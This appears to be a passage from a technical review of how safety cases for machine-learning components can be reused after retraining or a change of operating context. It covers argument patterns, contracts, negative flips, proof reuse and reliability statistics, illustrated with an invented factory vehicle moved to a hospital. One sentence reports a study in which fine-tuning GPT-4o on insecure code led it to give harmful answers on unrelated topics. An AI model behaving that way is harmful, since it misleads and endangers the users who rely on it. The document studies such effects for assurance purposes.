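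The pattern deliberately leaves out the list of hazards, the boundaries between the classes, the meaning of "disproportionate" and all the evidence. Engineers have to supply these for each system, sometimes from a regulator or a standard, and they can make mistakes. For example, if a maker grades its risks from A to D but defines A as intolerable, B as tolerable and D as negligible, the argument doesn't cover hazards of grade C, even though the tree looks complete. Kelly and McDermid list this kind of incomplete coverage among the pitfalls.

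Engineers can carry a pattern from one use to another because it leaves these items open. The cost of a second scanner might be disproportionate in a hall where ten trained workers a day cross the vehicle's path, but clearly justified in a hospital ward. The same pattern fits both places, but the engineers have to fill in the open items for each. Kelly and McDermid also found that some patterns work only within one industry, such as those for showing compliance with a nuclear regulator's principles. They support the approach with experience rather than measurements, and name one known use of the ALARP pattern, an industrial press.

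### Components developed before their system

A supplier that sells the same part to many car makers has to develop it before knowing which vehicles will use it. The automotive standard ISO 26262 therefore lets the supplier develop the part as a safety element out of context, which means developing it against assumed safety requirements. The car maker later checks whether the assumptions hold in its own design. The element can also be software. *Safetronic2025 First presentation overview* (Fraunhofer IKS, 2025) lists a talk by NVIDIA on qualifying the Linux operating system in this way at ASIL B, the second lowest of the standard's four integrity levels.

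Aviation has a counterpart in the guidance document DO-297, which covers computers shared by several aircraft functions. *Assuring Safety for Component Based Software Engineering* (Conmy and Bate, 2014) compares it with the automotive standard, ISO 26262. Aviation authorities certify only complete aircraft or engines, but they can approve a component's data, which makes the data easier to reuse. Designers who expect to reuse a component must describe its limits and assumptions in depth while they develop it for its first system, whereas the automotive route doesn't require a first system. Both routes depend on a good list of assumptions, and Conmy and Bate found that ISO 26262 mentions the need to manage mismatches without explaining how.

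Conmy and Bate's method starts with the component's developers, who write short arguments about its properties and attach the evidence. The engineers of the new system carry out a fresh hazard analysis, derive requirements from it, and try to match these to the properties argued for the component. The wording will often differ. For example, one program may need "guaranteed secure communication", while another offers a particular method of encryption. Someone has to judge whether that method is the right kind and secure enough, and record the reasoning in a "safety argument contract". If a mismatch requires a change to the design, the engineers should make that change first, because it may alter the hazard analysis and undo the matching.

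Conmy and Bate also want each argument to include a record of how good its evidence is, including who produced it, how old it is and which version of the component it concerns. For a learned component, the version matters most, since every retraining creates a new one. However, they limit the method to similar systems within one industry. They consider a direct comparison between trains, aircraft and cars potentially dangerous because, although all three brake and steer, their hazards and tolerances differ so much.

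### Contracts with assumptions and guarantees

Contracts, which can limit the reassessment after an update, can also set out the conditions for reuse. Šljivo and colleagues use two kinds. A strong contract contains assumptions *A* that must hold wherever anyone uses the component, and guarantees *G* that it then always provides. A weak contract adds assumptions *B* that hold only in some places, and guarantees *H* that depend on them:

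*If A holds, the component guarantees G. If A and B both hold, it also guarantees H.*

A minimum memory requirement would belong in *A*, because the component can't run without that much memory. The component's response time on a particular computer would belong in *H*, with that computer named in *B*. Each contract links to its evidence. If the component moves to a different computer, the engineer removes *H* and the timing tests from the argument but keeps *G* and its evidence.

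Šljivo and colleagues derive such contracts from an analysis of how failures spread. In one example, a component estimates the fuel in a tank from a fluctuating sensor, using a filter to correct "coarse" errors, meaning values outside the possible range. The filter's rule is that a coarse error at the input causes no failure at the output. If the developers wrote no rule for late values, the analysis can assume that a late input produces a late output, which it treats as the worst case. Software uses the rules for each part to calculate how a failure would travel through the whole system. It can then generate part of the safety argument for that system, leaving out details that don't apply there. Šljivo and colleagues tried the method on a component developed separately and then reused in a wheel loader.

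A learned detector fits this scheme less well than a filter. For the factory vehicle, *A* might require ten camera images a second, and *G* might guarantee a list of positions for each image. The guarantee that matters for safety, at most 1 miss in 1,000 encounters, would be in *H*. It holds only for people like those in the tests, so *B* would have to describe their clothing, posture and lighting. No one can list everything that the people in the training images had in common, whereas an engineer can look up how much memory a computer has. Nobody had thought to mention clothing before the white coveralls arrived. The detector can therefore fail at a new site that satisfies every assumption in the contract.

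### Three ways to change the operational design domain

Fraunhofer IESE's *ODD Change Management* distinguishes three situations in which a maker takes an existing system beyond its old operational design domain (ODD). The maker may start with a small ODD to limit the risk and widen it over time. It may take the system to a new region, for instance from Japan to Europe. It may also move the system to another application domain, as when a warehouse vehicle starts to carry goods along a public road to a nearby building.

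These changes affect the old safety case differently. When a maker widens an ODD, the new ODD still includes the old conditions, so the old tests remain relevant to them as long as the model stays the same. A new region may share most features with the old one but have different road signs or driving habits, and some conditions in the old tests may never occur there. A new application domain also brings new rules. The warehouse vehicle was subject to machinery rules and now has to satisfy road-vehicle rules, which require different documents and a different analysis of the surroundings.

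Fraunhofer IESE wants to limit the rework in all three cases to what is necessary. Engineers first build a model of the environment and link each element to the hazards and safety requirements that depend on it. They then group elements from the old and new environments under shared concepts, such as "Humans at Risk", which could include both a warehouse worker and a cyclist. When the maker adds cyclists to the ODD, software can follow the links from "cyclist" through the shared concept to the old requirement about stopping for workers and mark that requirement for review.

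An engineer still has to do the review. A cyclist may approach several times faster than a worker on foot, so the old stopping distance could be far too short. If the new environment contains something with no counterpart in the old one, such as a level crossing, the old design may have no requirement that covers it. Fraunhofer IESE has tested its approach in projects with customers in the car and machinery industries. It gives no figures for the work saved, and it sells training and services based on the method.

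The result also depends on how well engineers describe the environment. *A pledge for safety-aware operational environment analysis* (2023) notes that most vocabularies for describing public traffic serve verification and validation, although other activities also need the ODD. A tester may want to know how heavy the rain can get, while a hazard analyst needs to know who could be on the road and how badly a collision would hurt them.

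A common format would help manufacturers that move between regions. The trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International describes how a city could publish its downtown conditions in ASAM OpenODD, a machine-readable format. A manufacturer could then compare them with its vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) and select the tests that apply. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) builds the ODD from recorded data instead of having experts write it, and provides a formal way to compare two ODDs. Comparing ODDs, like searching a safety case for tags, misses anything nobody recorded, such as who walks along a corridor.

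Connecting all this to the safety case is still difficult. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023), a paper on driverless trains, lists two open problems: how to adapt a safety case automatically when the ODD changes, and how to reuse results from an earlier assessment. WMG's *Cross-Domain Safety Assurance for Automated Transport Systems* (2023) recommends a common framework for land, air and marine transport based on the ODD. A shared framework would make it easier to compare safety cases from different sectors, but each sector would still need its own evidence.

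### Templates for AI safety cases

Kelly and McDermid's patterns predate today's general-purpose AI models, whose developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. Lee and colleagues provide safety-case templates and patterns for such models. In their terms, a template is a blueprint for a complete safety case, and a pattern is a smaller piece of reasoning that deals with one recurring problem. Their templates draw on a catalogue of claims, arguments and evidence. For example, a claim that a model lacks some harmful ability needs evidence from attempts to elicit that ability. The four patterns deal with abilities that emerge in testing, tasks without a known right answer, repeated updates, and decisions about whether a risk is below an acceptable threshold.

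Lee and colleagues apply their approach to an AI system that evaluates tenders for a government. Such tasks often have no agreed correct answer to score the system against. According to Lee and colleagues, developers of these systems often compare them with an existing human or automated process and argue that the new system is no worse. But the existing process may never have received formal certification.

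Such an argument is hard to carry into a new use because the comparison changes. A maker might show that its vehicle hits fewer people than the factory's forklift drivers do, but this would not show that it is safer than a hospital's porters, who push their trolleys slowly and can talk to patients. The maker could keep the form of the argument, but it would need new data on both the vehicle and the porters.

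Lee and colleagues also envisage a registry where government agencies would store and share validated safety cases and trace changes to them. If an assessor found a flaw in an argument that had been copied, the registry could show which other systems depended on it, provided their makers had recorded the connection.

### Safety cases assembled from modules

Some systems change their own structure during operation. For example, a robot in a fleet might use another robot's distance sensor after its own has failed. There can be too many possible combinations for engineers to assess each one beforehand. Mirzaei, Cârlan and colleagues (2022), in *Design-time Specification of Dynamic Modular Safety Cases*, propose that software assemble a suitable safety case each time the structure changes.

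Mirzaei and colleagues divide the system into services for sensing, computing and movement. Engineers write one module of the safety case for each service and each safety property it must have. The service "obstacle mapping", for example, combines a distance sensor, obstacle detection and a program that draws a map. Each of these basic services has a module with its own evidence, and a further module contains the argument that the combination is safe. When a sensor fails, software lists the services that are still available and works out the ways to connect them. It then builds a safety case for each possible configuration from the modules, and the system may choose only a configuration whose safety case holds. Mirzaei and colleagues use two robots in a factory to illustrate how engineers would prepare the modules.

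The method assumes that the arguments for the basic services stay valid, because a reconfiguration changes only the connections between them. This is doubtful for learned components. A person detector tested with one robot's camera may miss more people when used with another robot's camera that is closer to the floor. The detector is unchanged, but its old miss rate no longer applies. Retraining breaks the assumption more directly because it changes the basic service itself. The maker would have to add new evidence to the argument for that service before the service could be used in any robot.

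In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (2026), Zhao proposes that software calculate how safety properties combine. Each property is recorded in a "formal safety assertion" that gives its name, a description, the measurement and its value, the evidence and the context. One example states that an image classifier keeps an accuracy of 0.85 under a certain kind of attack. The context names the network design, the data set and the software version. The evidence includes a hash, a digital fingerprint of the tested model. Retraining the model changes the hash, so software can tell that the old result belongs to a different version.

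Zhao defines three operations on these assertions:

- **Propagation** determines what happens to a property when developers process a component further. A data set may be certified free of personal information, but a model trained on data can memorise parts of it. The yes-or-no statement about the data therefore becomes a score between 0 and 1 for the model, which developers measure by attacking it.
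- **Aggregation** combines properties of components that work side by side. If two models have robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6, a cautious rule gives the pair the lower score, 0.6.
- **Dependency** makes one property conditional on others. A system counts as "truthful" only if someone has verified both the accuracy of its data and its ability to find the right documents.

The aggregation example shows how easily such a calculation can go wrong. Suppose the scores are the shares of people that two detectors recognise, and the vehicle brakes only if both detect someone. The first misses 20% of people and the second misses 40%. If no one is missed by both, the vehicle brakes for only 40% of people, so even the lower score, 60%, overestimates how often it brakes. If the vehicle instead brakes whenever either detector reports a person, it brakes for at least 80%. Zhao notes that other formulas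 may suit other ways of combining models. In a safety case, the choice of formula would need its own justification.

Zhao's prototype can block the release of a system that violates a written policy. The case study is a language model that looks up documents before it answers, so it doesn't test whether the calculations work for machines that move among people.

### One design for cars, trains and spacecraft

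SAFEXPLAIN, a European research project that ran from October 2022 to September 2025, applied common methods and software to three sectors. insideHPC's *BSC's SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025) describes the project's example system as a skeleton of replaceable blocks for tasks such as inference, supervision and diagnosis. In the version shown, the learned component influences decisions but doesn't make them alone.

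The sectors also shared a development procedure, SAFEXPLAIN's *AI-FSM* (2024), which adds steps for AI to a company's existing safety management. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1* describes architectures in which the learned component provides additional information, intervenes in safety management, or performs the safety function itself. All three applications used the same type of NVIDIA computer and the same middleware, the software that connects programs with the hardware. The partners first built a common example with most of the shared elements, and found it useful for preparing the real applications.

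The learned components had a different task in each sector. The car had to detect lanes and objects. AIODP's *Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains* (2023) says the train had to locate people and obstacles on the track and in the way of its doors. For the spacecraft, AIKO's *SAFEXPLAIN* describes a model that estimates the position and orientation of another satellite from black-and-white images during an approach.

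The partners therefore had to redo the work that depends on the surroundings. exida Development's *Scenarios catalogue and Triggering Condition* (2025) defines a separate set of scenarios for each sector. According to the Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC), which coordinated the project, each sector also has its own safety standards, so the partners planned to adapt their approach to certification for cars and trains and to qualification for spacecraft.

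These results come from demonstrations. HiPEAC's *Making certifiable AI a reality for critical systems* (2025) calls the first three versions of the common example "toy examples". The later car system, described in SAFEXPLAIN's *DS3.1 Automotive Safety Demonstration* (2025), drives in a simulator. AIKO reports that its diagnostics detected every fault the team introduced in a live demonstration, including sensor noise and delayed images, but the team had chosen those faults. The same consortium developed all three applications side by side rather than adapting a finished car system for a train. The project is therefore good evidence that one skeleton can fit three sectors, but not that the second sector takes much less work than the first.

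### The factory brake in a hospital corridor

Suppose the maker of the factory vehicle wants to sell it to a hospital, where it would carry meals and linen along a ward corridor. In the factory, the vehicle travels at 2 m/s, takes 0.5 s to react, slows at 2 m/s² and brakes for any person within 2 m. The hospital would limit it to 1 m/s. Like the factory, the hospital and its figures are invented. An engineer checks each assumption behind the old design, including some that nobody wrote down.

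| Assumption in the factory | Situation in the hospital | Result | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle travels at no more than 2 m/s | It travels at 1 m/s | Holds | The braking calculation still works |
| The floor allows braking at 2 m/s² | Cleaners mop the floor several times a day | Must be retested | Measure braking on the wet floor |
| The hall has its normal lighting | The corridor is dim at night and has glare from a window by day | Must be retested | Test the detector in both conditions |
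| People wear ordinary work clothes | Patients wear gowns or lie under blankets | Fails | Collect images, retrain the detector and test it again |
| Most people can step aside if the detector misses them | Some patients cannot | Fails | Set a stricter limit on misses |
| Stopping is always safe | A stopped vehicle could block a bed on its way to emergency surgery | Fails | Analyse the new hazard and provide a way to clear the corridor |

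The lower speed makes the wet floor less of a problem. On a dry floor, the vehicle stops in 0.5 + 1² / (2 × 2) = 0.75 m, so the 2 m rule leaves 1.25 m to spare. If the vehicle can brake at only 0.5 m/s² on the wet floor, it needs 0.5 + 1² / (2 × 0.5) = 1.5 m, which is still within the 2 m limit if the person isn't moving. The wet-floor test only has to show that the vehicle can brake at about 0.33 m/s² or more.

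The maker might also want to protect a confused patient who walks towards the vehicle at 1.2 m/s. On the dry floor, the vehicle stops within 1 s, while the patient covers 1.2 m. Adding the vehicle's stopping distance gives 1.95 m, just within the rule. On the wet floor, stopping takes 2.5 s and the patient covers 3 m, for a total of 4.5 m. The old rule is therefore enough for a wet floor or an approaching patient, but not for both.

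A bigger problem is that some patients can't step aside. In the factory, the vehicle meets 10 people a day and fails to detect at most 1 in 1,000, or one person every 100 days. If nine in ten workers notice the vehicle in time and move away, it hits someone about once every 1,000 days. The maker accepted the 1-in-1,000 limit partly because workers usually move away, though the safety case never mentions this.

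In the hospital, the vehicle meets 50 people a day, and 20 of them are patients who can't move out of its way. The other 30 are as alert as the factory workers, so only one in ten misses among them leads to a collision. With the old limit, the expected number of collisions per day is (20 + 3) / 1,000 = 0.023, or one in about 43 days. To get back to one collision in 1,000 days, the vehicle can miss no more than one person in 23,000. The maker would need about 69,000 staged encounters without a miss to support this figure with 95% confidence. At two minutes each, these would take 2,300 hours, compared with 100 hours for the original tests.

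The maker would probably add the laser scanner considered for the factory. If the scanner misses 1 person in 100, the camera's detector can be allowed to miss at most 1 in 230 of the people the scanner misses, instead of 1 in 10. The scanner would also stop the vehicle for every parked trolley, which would make the blocked-corridor problem worse.

The maker can still reuse much of the design in the hospital, including the arrangement of camera, rule and brake, the formula for the stopping distance and the outline of the safety argument. It can also keep the brake and its test results if the vehicle carries no more weight than before. But it can't reuse the results of the 3,000 staged encounters, because they involved the old detector and people in work clothes.

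The maker could reduce the new work by keeping the vehicle in a service corridor that only staff use, where no emergency beds would pass. If the vehicle met no more than 10 people a day and they could step aside as easily as the factory workers, the old limit of 1 miss in 1,000 would still be suitable. The maker would still have to repeat the floor and lighting tests and train the detector on hospital uniforms. The hospital would have to carry the meals from there to the wards some other way and make sure that no patient could wander in through an unlocked door.

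## Whether evidence about the old model holds for the new one

In the hospital example, the results of the 3,000 staged encounters lost their value because both the detector and the people had changed. Routine retraining often changes only the detector, which makes it harder to judge how much the old evidence is worth. People who want to reassess the whole model after every update give that evidence very little weight, but transfer assurance saves work only if some of it still counts. How much counts depends on whether the evidence is test results, mathematical proofs or a record of safe operation.

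### Test results and negative flips

Suppose that a classifier gets 950 of 1,000 test cases right and its retrained version gets 960 right. Retraining may have corrected ten errors and changed nothing else. But the same totals could also come from a much larger change:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 930 cases | 20 cases |
| Old model wrong | 30 cases | 20 cases |

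Here, retraining has corrected 30 errors and introduced 20 new ones, which are the negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) measures them with the negative flip rate:

*negative flip rate = cases that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong / all cases*

In the example, the rate is 20 / 1,000 = 2%. It cannot exceed the new model's error rate, so it looks small for any accurate model. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) therefore divides it by the new model's error rate. The result here is 2% / 4% = 50%, which means the old model was right in half of the cases that the new model gets wrong.

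Flips are most dangerous when they are concentrated in one group, as with the patients with a pacemaker. If all 20 were among 40 images of crouching people, the new detector would miss at least half of these people. The overall improvement is also less certain than it looks. The new model is right on 30 of the 50 cases where the two models differ. If the models were equally good, the new one would still do at least this well about 10% of the time.

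*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that ordinary training allows such flips because it reduces the average error without constraining the answer to any particular case. The paper also describes flips in robustness, where the new model may still classify an image correctly but be fooled by a small deliberate alteration that didn't fool the old model. A maker who reran only the unaltered images would not notice these flips.

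Recent measurements, such as those on Prastalo and Jablonka's chemistry networks and the text classifiers in the Alteron pilot, suggest that flips are common, but they don't give a rate that a vehicle maker could rely on. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that training robots on more data they collected themselves often brings modest gains, which level off and can turn into losses.

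Retraining a foundation model may change its behavior on subjects far from the new training data. After Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, the model sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. A developer who retested only its programming would have missed this change.

### Training a model to keep its correct answers

Developers can reduce flips by changing what the training rewards. One simple way is to count an error more heavily if the old model got the same example right:

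*training error = ordinary error + λ × error on examples that the old model got right*

With λ = 0, this is ordinary training. As λ increases, training puts more weight on preserving the old model's correct answers, which leaves the new model less freedom to improve elsewhere. The penalty doesn't protect the old model's mistakes, so it suits this purpose better than training the new model to copy all of the old one's answers.

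Developers can also choose their new data to reduce flips. In active learning, they select the unlabelled examples they expect to be most useful and pay people to label only those. *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) describes a way of selecting examples that aims to reduce flips, using a separate set of labelled cases as a guide. The 2024 paper on robustness changes the training method to reduce flips in both accuracy and robustness.

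These methods make an old claim more likely to still be true, but they don't prove it. The penalty applies to training examples, and a model that keeps all its correct answers there can still lose some on new images, so the maker still has to test the new model.

The strict view is right about test results, because they describe the old weights, which retraining replaces. But the test cases may still be usable. If the maker of the factory vehicle recorded the camera images during the 3,000 staged encounters, it can run the new detector on those recordings in far less than the 100 hours it would take to stage the encounters again. The developers must not have trained on the recordings, and the maker still has to measure the new version's reaction time on the vehicle's own computer.

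Recordings are less useful for testing a component that steers. If the new version turns left where the old one went straight, the camera's view would no longer match the recording from then on, so the maker needs a simulator or new test drives. Retesting everything therefore takes much less work for a detector than for a controller.

A change plan's acceptance criteria could include a maximum negative flip rate for each important group, measured against both the latest version and the original. A plan that only requires accuracy not to fall would allow the version with 20 new errors.

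### How a proof carries over to a changed network

A mathematical proof about a neural network covers infinitely many inputs at once. For example, it might show that a stop sign remains a stop sign to the network however someone changes the brightness of the pixels, provided that no pixel changes by more than 2%. Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, write such a property as:

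*for every input x in D_in, the output f(x) is in D_out*

Here *D_in* is the set of inputs considered, *f* is the network and *D_out* is the set of safe outputs. A common way to prove the property is to calculate, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain each neuron's value. If the ranges at the last layer lie entirely within the safe outputs, the property is proved.

Cheng and Yan reuse these ranges after fine-tuning. For each layer of the new network, the software checks whether any input within the layer's old input ranges could produce an output outside its old output ranges. If every layer passes and the last one produces only safe outputs, the property also holds for the new network. Each check involves only one layer, so several computers can run the checks at the same time. If one layer fails, the software widens its ranges and follows the effect through the later layers.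 Once the values fall back within the old ranges, the rest of the old proof applies. In the worst case, the first layer fails, the values never return to the old ranges, and the software has to prove everything again.

The same idea works when the network stays the same but must handle a wider range of inputs. In one of Cheng and Yan's examples, a network has two inputs between −1 and 1, and the old proof allows one of its neurons to have any value from 0 to 12. When the upper limit of both inputs rises to 1.1, an exact calculation gives a maximum of 6.2 for that neuron, so the old proof still holds. A quicker calculation gives 12.4, which is too high to show this, because it adds the largest values of two earlier neurons even though no input can make both that large at once. The software needed the exact calculation for only the first two layers.

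Cheng and Yan tried the method on a one-tenth-scale car that follows a track using a camera. They fine-tuned its network several times with the image-processing layers frozen and proved the property again for each version. Each new proof took 4% to 38% as long as the original. When they only widened the range of inputs, the proof took 0.2% to 5% as long. The figures for the fine-tuned networks count only the longest of the checks that ran in parallel, so part of the saving comes from using more processors. The available tools couldn't handle the whole network, so the proofs began after the frozen layers and apply to the numbers those layers produce, not to the camera images.

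### How much time the reuse saves

Two later tools reuse proofs about an image classifier after developers have compressed it. Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022) present one of them, FANC, in *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks*. While proving a property of the original network, FANC marks out a region at a middle layer from which the network always reaches the right answer. It then adapts this region to the compressed network. If the compressed network maps all the inputs being checked into the adapted region, FANC doesn't need to examine the remaining layers.

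*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, which works with a more exact type of proof. When a calculation is too rough to settle a question, the verifier splits the question into two cases, such as one where a certain neuron is active and one where it isn't. It repeats this until every case is settled. These splits form a tree, and finding good ones takes much of the time. IVAN takes the old network's tree, removes the splits that didn't help, and starts verifying the new network with the rest. In its best result, this reduced the tree from 345 nodes to 28 and the time from 76 seconds to under 2.

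| Tool | Change to the network | Speed compared with a new proof |
|---|---|---|
| FANC | Stores the weights at lower precision | 1.55 times as fast (median), 4.1 at best |
| FANC | Removes 10 to 90% of the weights | 1.48 times as fast (median), 2.8 at best |
| IVAN | Stores the weights as 16-bit numbers | 1.9 to 4.4 times as fast |
| IVAN | Stores the weights as 8-bit numbers | 1.25 to 2.0 times as fast |
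| IVAN | Changes every weight at random by 2% | 1.3 to 2.0 times as fast |
| IVAN | Changes every weight at random by 10% | 0.6 to 1.05 times as fast |

The IVAN figures are averages for each of five networks with between 512 and 9,508 neurons. The tool did better on compressed versions of small aircraft collision avoidance networks with 300 neurons each, averaging 3.8 times the speed. With the 10% random change, four of the five image networks took longer to verify than without the old tree, because reusing the tree caused the verifier to make unsuitable splits. Ugare and colleagues note that even the 2% change disturbs a network more than compression or fine-tuning usually does.

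Later work has made modest improvements. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, first check the cases most likely to contain a violation. On 1,445 problems from 15 compressed networks, their tool was faster than IVAN at finding violations and about as fast when the property held. This would help a maker who wants to reject a bad version quickly.

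Researchers have also studied reuse on unchanged networks, where a verifier has to prove many similar properties. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reports up to 1.9 times the ordinary speed. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, found that reuse can also slow the verifier down. Reuse works poorly if the inputs activate different neurons, because a region wide enough to cover them all is too imprecise to prove anything. Their tool first examines a small sample and abandons reuse if it is unlikely to help. On average, it ran 1.13 times as fast as the existing method. After retraining a network, a maker could use a similar trial to decide whether to start from the old proof.

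Reusing a proof is a form of partial reassessment that can save work without adding risk, because an incremental verifier still has to prove the property for the new network. If it starts from an unsuitable tree, it only takes longer. A change impact analysis is riskier because an engineer may wrongly decide that an update doesn't affect a claim, which leaves a false claim in the safety case.

This is a small area of research, though, and most of these experiments compressed a network rather than retraining it on new data. IVAN also requires the new network to have the same structure as the old one. The networks tested are much smaller than those in many products, and the properties proved are limited. A proof that small changes in brightness don't affect the answer doesn't show whether the factory's detector recognises a person in white coveralls, since nobody can write a formula for all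 images of such people.

### Why the vehicle needs 2,995 encounters

Staged encounters and normal operation can both support a claim about how rarely a detector misses someone. Suppose that it misses each person with probability *p* and that encounters are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* encounters without a miss is:

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

The maker wants to show that *p* is below 1 in 1,000. A detector exactly at this limit has a 0.999ⁿ chance of passing the test by luck, and a worse detector has a smaller chance. For 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5%:

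*0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2*

The maker therefore needs 2,995 encounters without a miss, which the earlier examples rounded to 3,000. To allow for one miss, it has to plan about 4,740 encounters from the start.

The result depends heavily on the encounters being independent. Suppose the maker hires 30 volunteers and each walks past the vehicle 100 times. If the detector never recognises 1% of people, there is a 0.99³⁰ ≈ 74% chance that none of the volunteers is among them. The detector would then pass all 3,000 encounters even though its miss rate was ten times the limit. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, address one form of this problem by treating the chance of a failure immediately after another failure as a separate unknown, since it may be much higher than the overall chance of failure.

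Frequent retraining makes 2,995 encounters hard to reach in normal operation. The factory vehicle meets 10 people a day, so it would need 300 days. If the maker retrains the detector every 90 days, each version meets only 900 people. With no misses, that supports an upper limit of about 1 in 300 on the miss rate. Over a year, the vehicle would meet 3,650 people, which would be enough if the maker could combine the versions' records. But combining them assumes that every version has the same miss rate, and the retraining was supposed to change that rate.

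### Partial credit for the old version's record

Conservative Bayesian inference is a compromise between counting the old model's record in full and ignoring it. Bayesian methods start with a belief about the failure rate and update it with evidence. Usually an assessor has to state how likely every possible failure rate is, which is hard to justify. In the conservative version, the assessor states only a few defensible beliefs, and the calculation uses the worst case for everything else.

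Consider a single detector first. Based on its design and earlier tests, the assessor is 80% sure that it misses no more than 1 person in 10,000. In the worst case that fits this belief, there is an 80% chance that the rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 and a 20% chance that it is just above the limit of 1 in 1,000. After *n* encounters without a miss, the confidence that the detector meets the limit is:

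*0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.999ⁿ)*

This reaches 95% after 1,731 encounters instead of 2,995. The reduction comes entirely from the initial 80%, so an assessor who was too optimistic about the design would stop testing too early.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, extend the calculation to an old and a new situation. Their example is a self-driving car that operates in the same city in winter and then in summer. The assessor states three beliefs:

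- There is an 80% chance that the car fails in no more than 1 in 10,000 winter scenarios.
- There is an 80% chance that the same is true in summer.
- There is a 90% chance that the car's failure rate in summer is no higher than in winter.

Under the third belief, the winter record counts as evidence about the summer. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the confidence that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raises it to 89.9%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculate that the 1,000 old scenarios replace about 120 new ones. More winter driving would raise the confidence very little, because it can't reduce the 10% chance that summer is worse.

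These figures may be too high. With 200 summer scenarios and no winter ones, the formula for a single detector applies, and under the same beliefs it gives 82.7% instead of 84.4%. The paper omits its proof for brevity, and a maker should recalculate the figures before using them in a safety case. The difference doesn't affect the main point that the old model's record can justify a small, limited increase in confidence in the new one.

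In this example, only the season changes. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the software for future work. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) reports that other researchers have applied the approach to updated vehicles by assuming that the update is an improvement, or by adding a belief that the software has no faults. The paper also describes staged deployment, in which a maker starts with little exposure to risk and extends the vehicles' use as the record of safe operation grows.

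Makers can claim the least credit for earlier evidence when testing for extremely rare events, where they need it most. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) concludes that other evidence could replace much of this testing only if it supported very strong initial beliefs. Established methods for building such beliefs often don't work for machine learning, which makes operational testing even more important, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) notes.

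### Is the new version really no worse?

Applying evidence about the old model to the new one depends on the belief that the new situation is no worse than the old one. Regulators use similar principles, such as the FDA's substantial equivalence and the transport rule that a new system should be "globally at least equivalent" to the existing one. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out that such principles don't specify how much an earlier judgment should count once new evidence arrives.

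For the change of season, the assessor can support the 90% figure with weather and traffic data. In the example, difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. The assessor can't make such a comparison for a retrained model, because the network has changed while the roads are the same. Higher accuracy provides some support, but only weak support if the gain is small. In the example with 1,000 cases, correcting 30 errors while introducing 20 new ones would still leave considerable doubt.

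A maker could also look at its own history. If 18 of its last 20 updates were no worse than the versions they replaced, 90% would be a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that the next routine update will be no worse than the current version. That estimate would not suit an unusual update, such as a change to a different kind of network. The maker would also need a reliable way to judge the earlier updates, which for rare failures again requires a lot of operating time.

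### Measuring how far a change has spread

Partial reassessment depends on retraining having changed the model's behavior only where the developer intended. Freezing most of the layers doesn't guarantee this, since the retrained layers affect every answer, so the developer has to measure whether behavior also changed elsewhere.

The most direct method is to run both versions on the same recordings and compare their answers. The new detector can miss a person only if the old one also missed that person or if the case is a negative flip. Therefore:

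*new miss rate ≤ old miss rate + negative flip rate*

Old test results can then be reused, provided that they were better than necessary. Suppose the old detector missed nobody in 7,376 encounters, which shows with 97.5% confidence that its miss rate is below 1 in 2,000. The maker then runs both versions on another 7,376 recorded encounters and finds that the new version missed nobody the old one detected. This shows with the same confidence that the negative flip rate is also below 1 in 2,000. Together, the two results show with at least 95% confidence that the new detector's miss rate is below 1 in 1,000. If the old detector had been tested on only 2,995 encounters without a miss, that would be just enough to show with 95% confidence that its own miss rate was below 1 in 1,000, with no margin for negative flips.

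The comparison needs no labels, because software can find every person whom the old version reported and the new one didn't. A maker with many vehicles can therefore use recordings from normal operation. Twenty vehicles that each meet 10 people a day would supply the 7,376 encounters in 37 days. A single vehicle would take two years, and staging 2,995 new encounters would be quicker.

Where the differences occur matters as much as how many there are. After the retraining for white coveralls, the maker would expect most differences to involve white objects or people in coveralls. If they do, it has some reason to keep its claims about ordinary clothing and concentrate its new tests on coveralls. If the differences also involve people in blue overalls at the other end of the hall, the change was not limited to the expected cases, and the maker should repeat all the tests. The recordings must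 also include unusual cases, because a comparison can't reveal a flip in a situation nobody recorded.

Where a proof exists, the developer can sometimes calculate how much change it tolerates. Ugare and colleagues derive a limit for changes to the weights of the last layer:

*permitted change = safety margin of the old proof / (‖C‖ × η)*

The permitted change is a limit on the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the individual weights. *C* describes how the property combines the network's outputs, and *η* is the largest possible size of the last layer's input. Suppose the property is that the score for "person" is higher than the score for "background". Then *C* is (1, −1), and its length is √2 ≈ 1.41. If the proof has a margin of 2 and *η* is 10, the permitted change is 2 / (10 × 1.41) ≈ 0.14. In a last layer with 200 weights, the developer could change every weight by 0.01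 and the old proof would still hold. Their work has no comparable formula for changes throughout the network.

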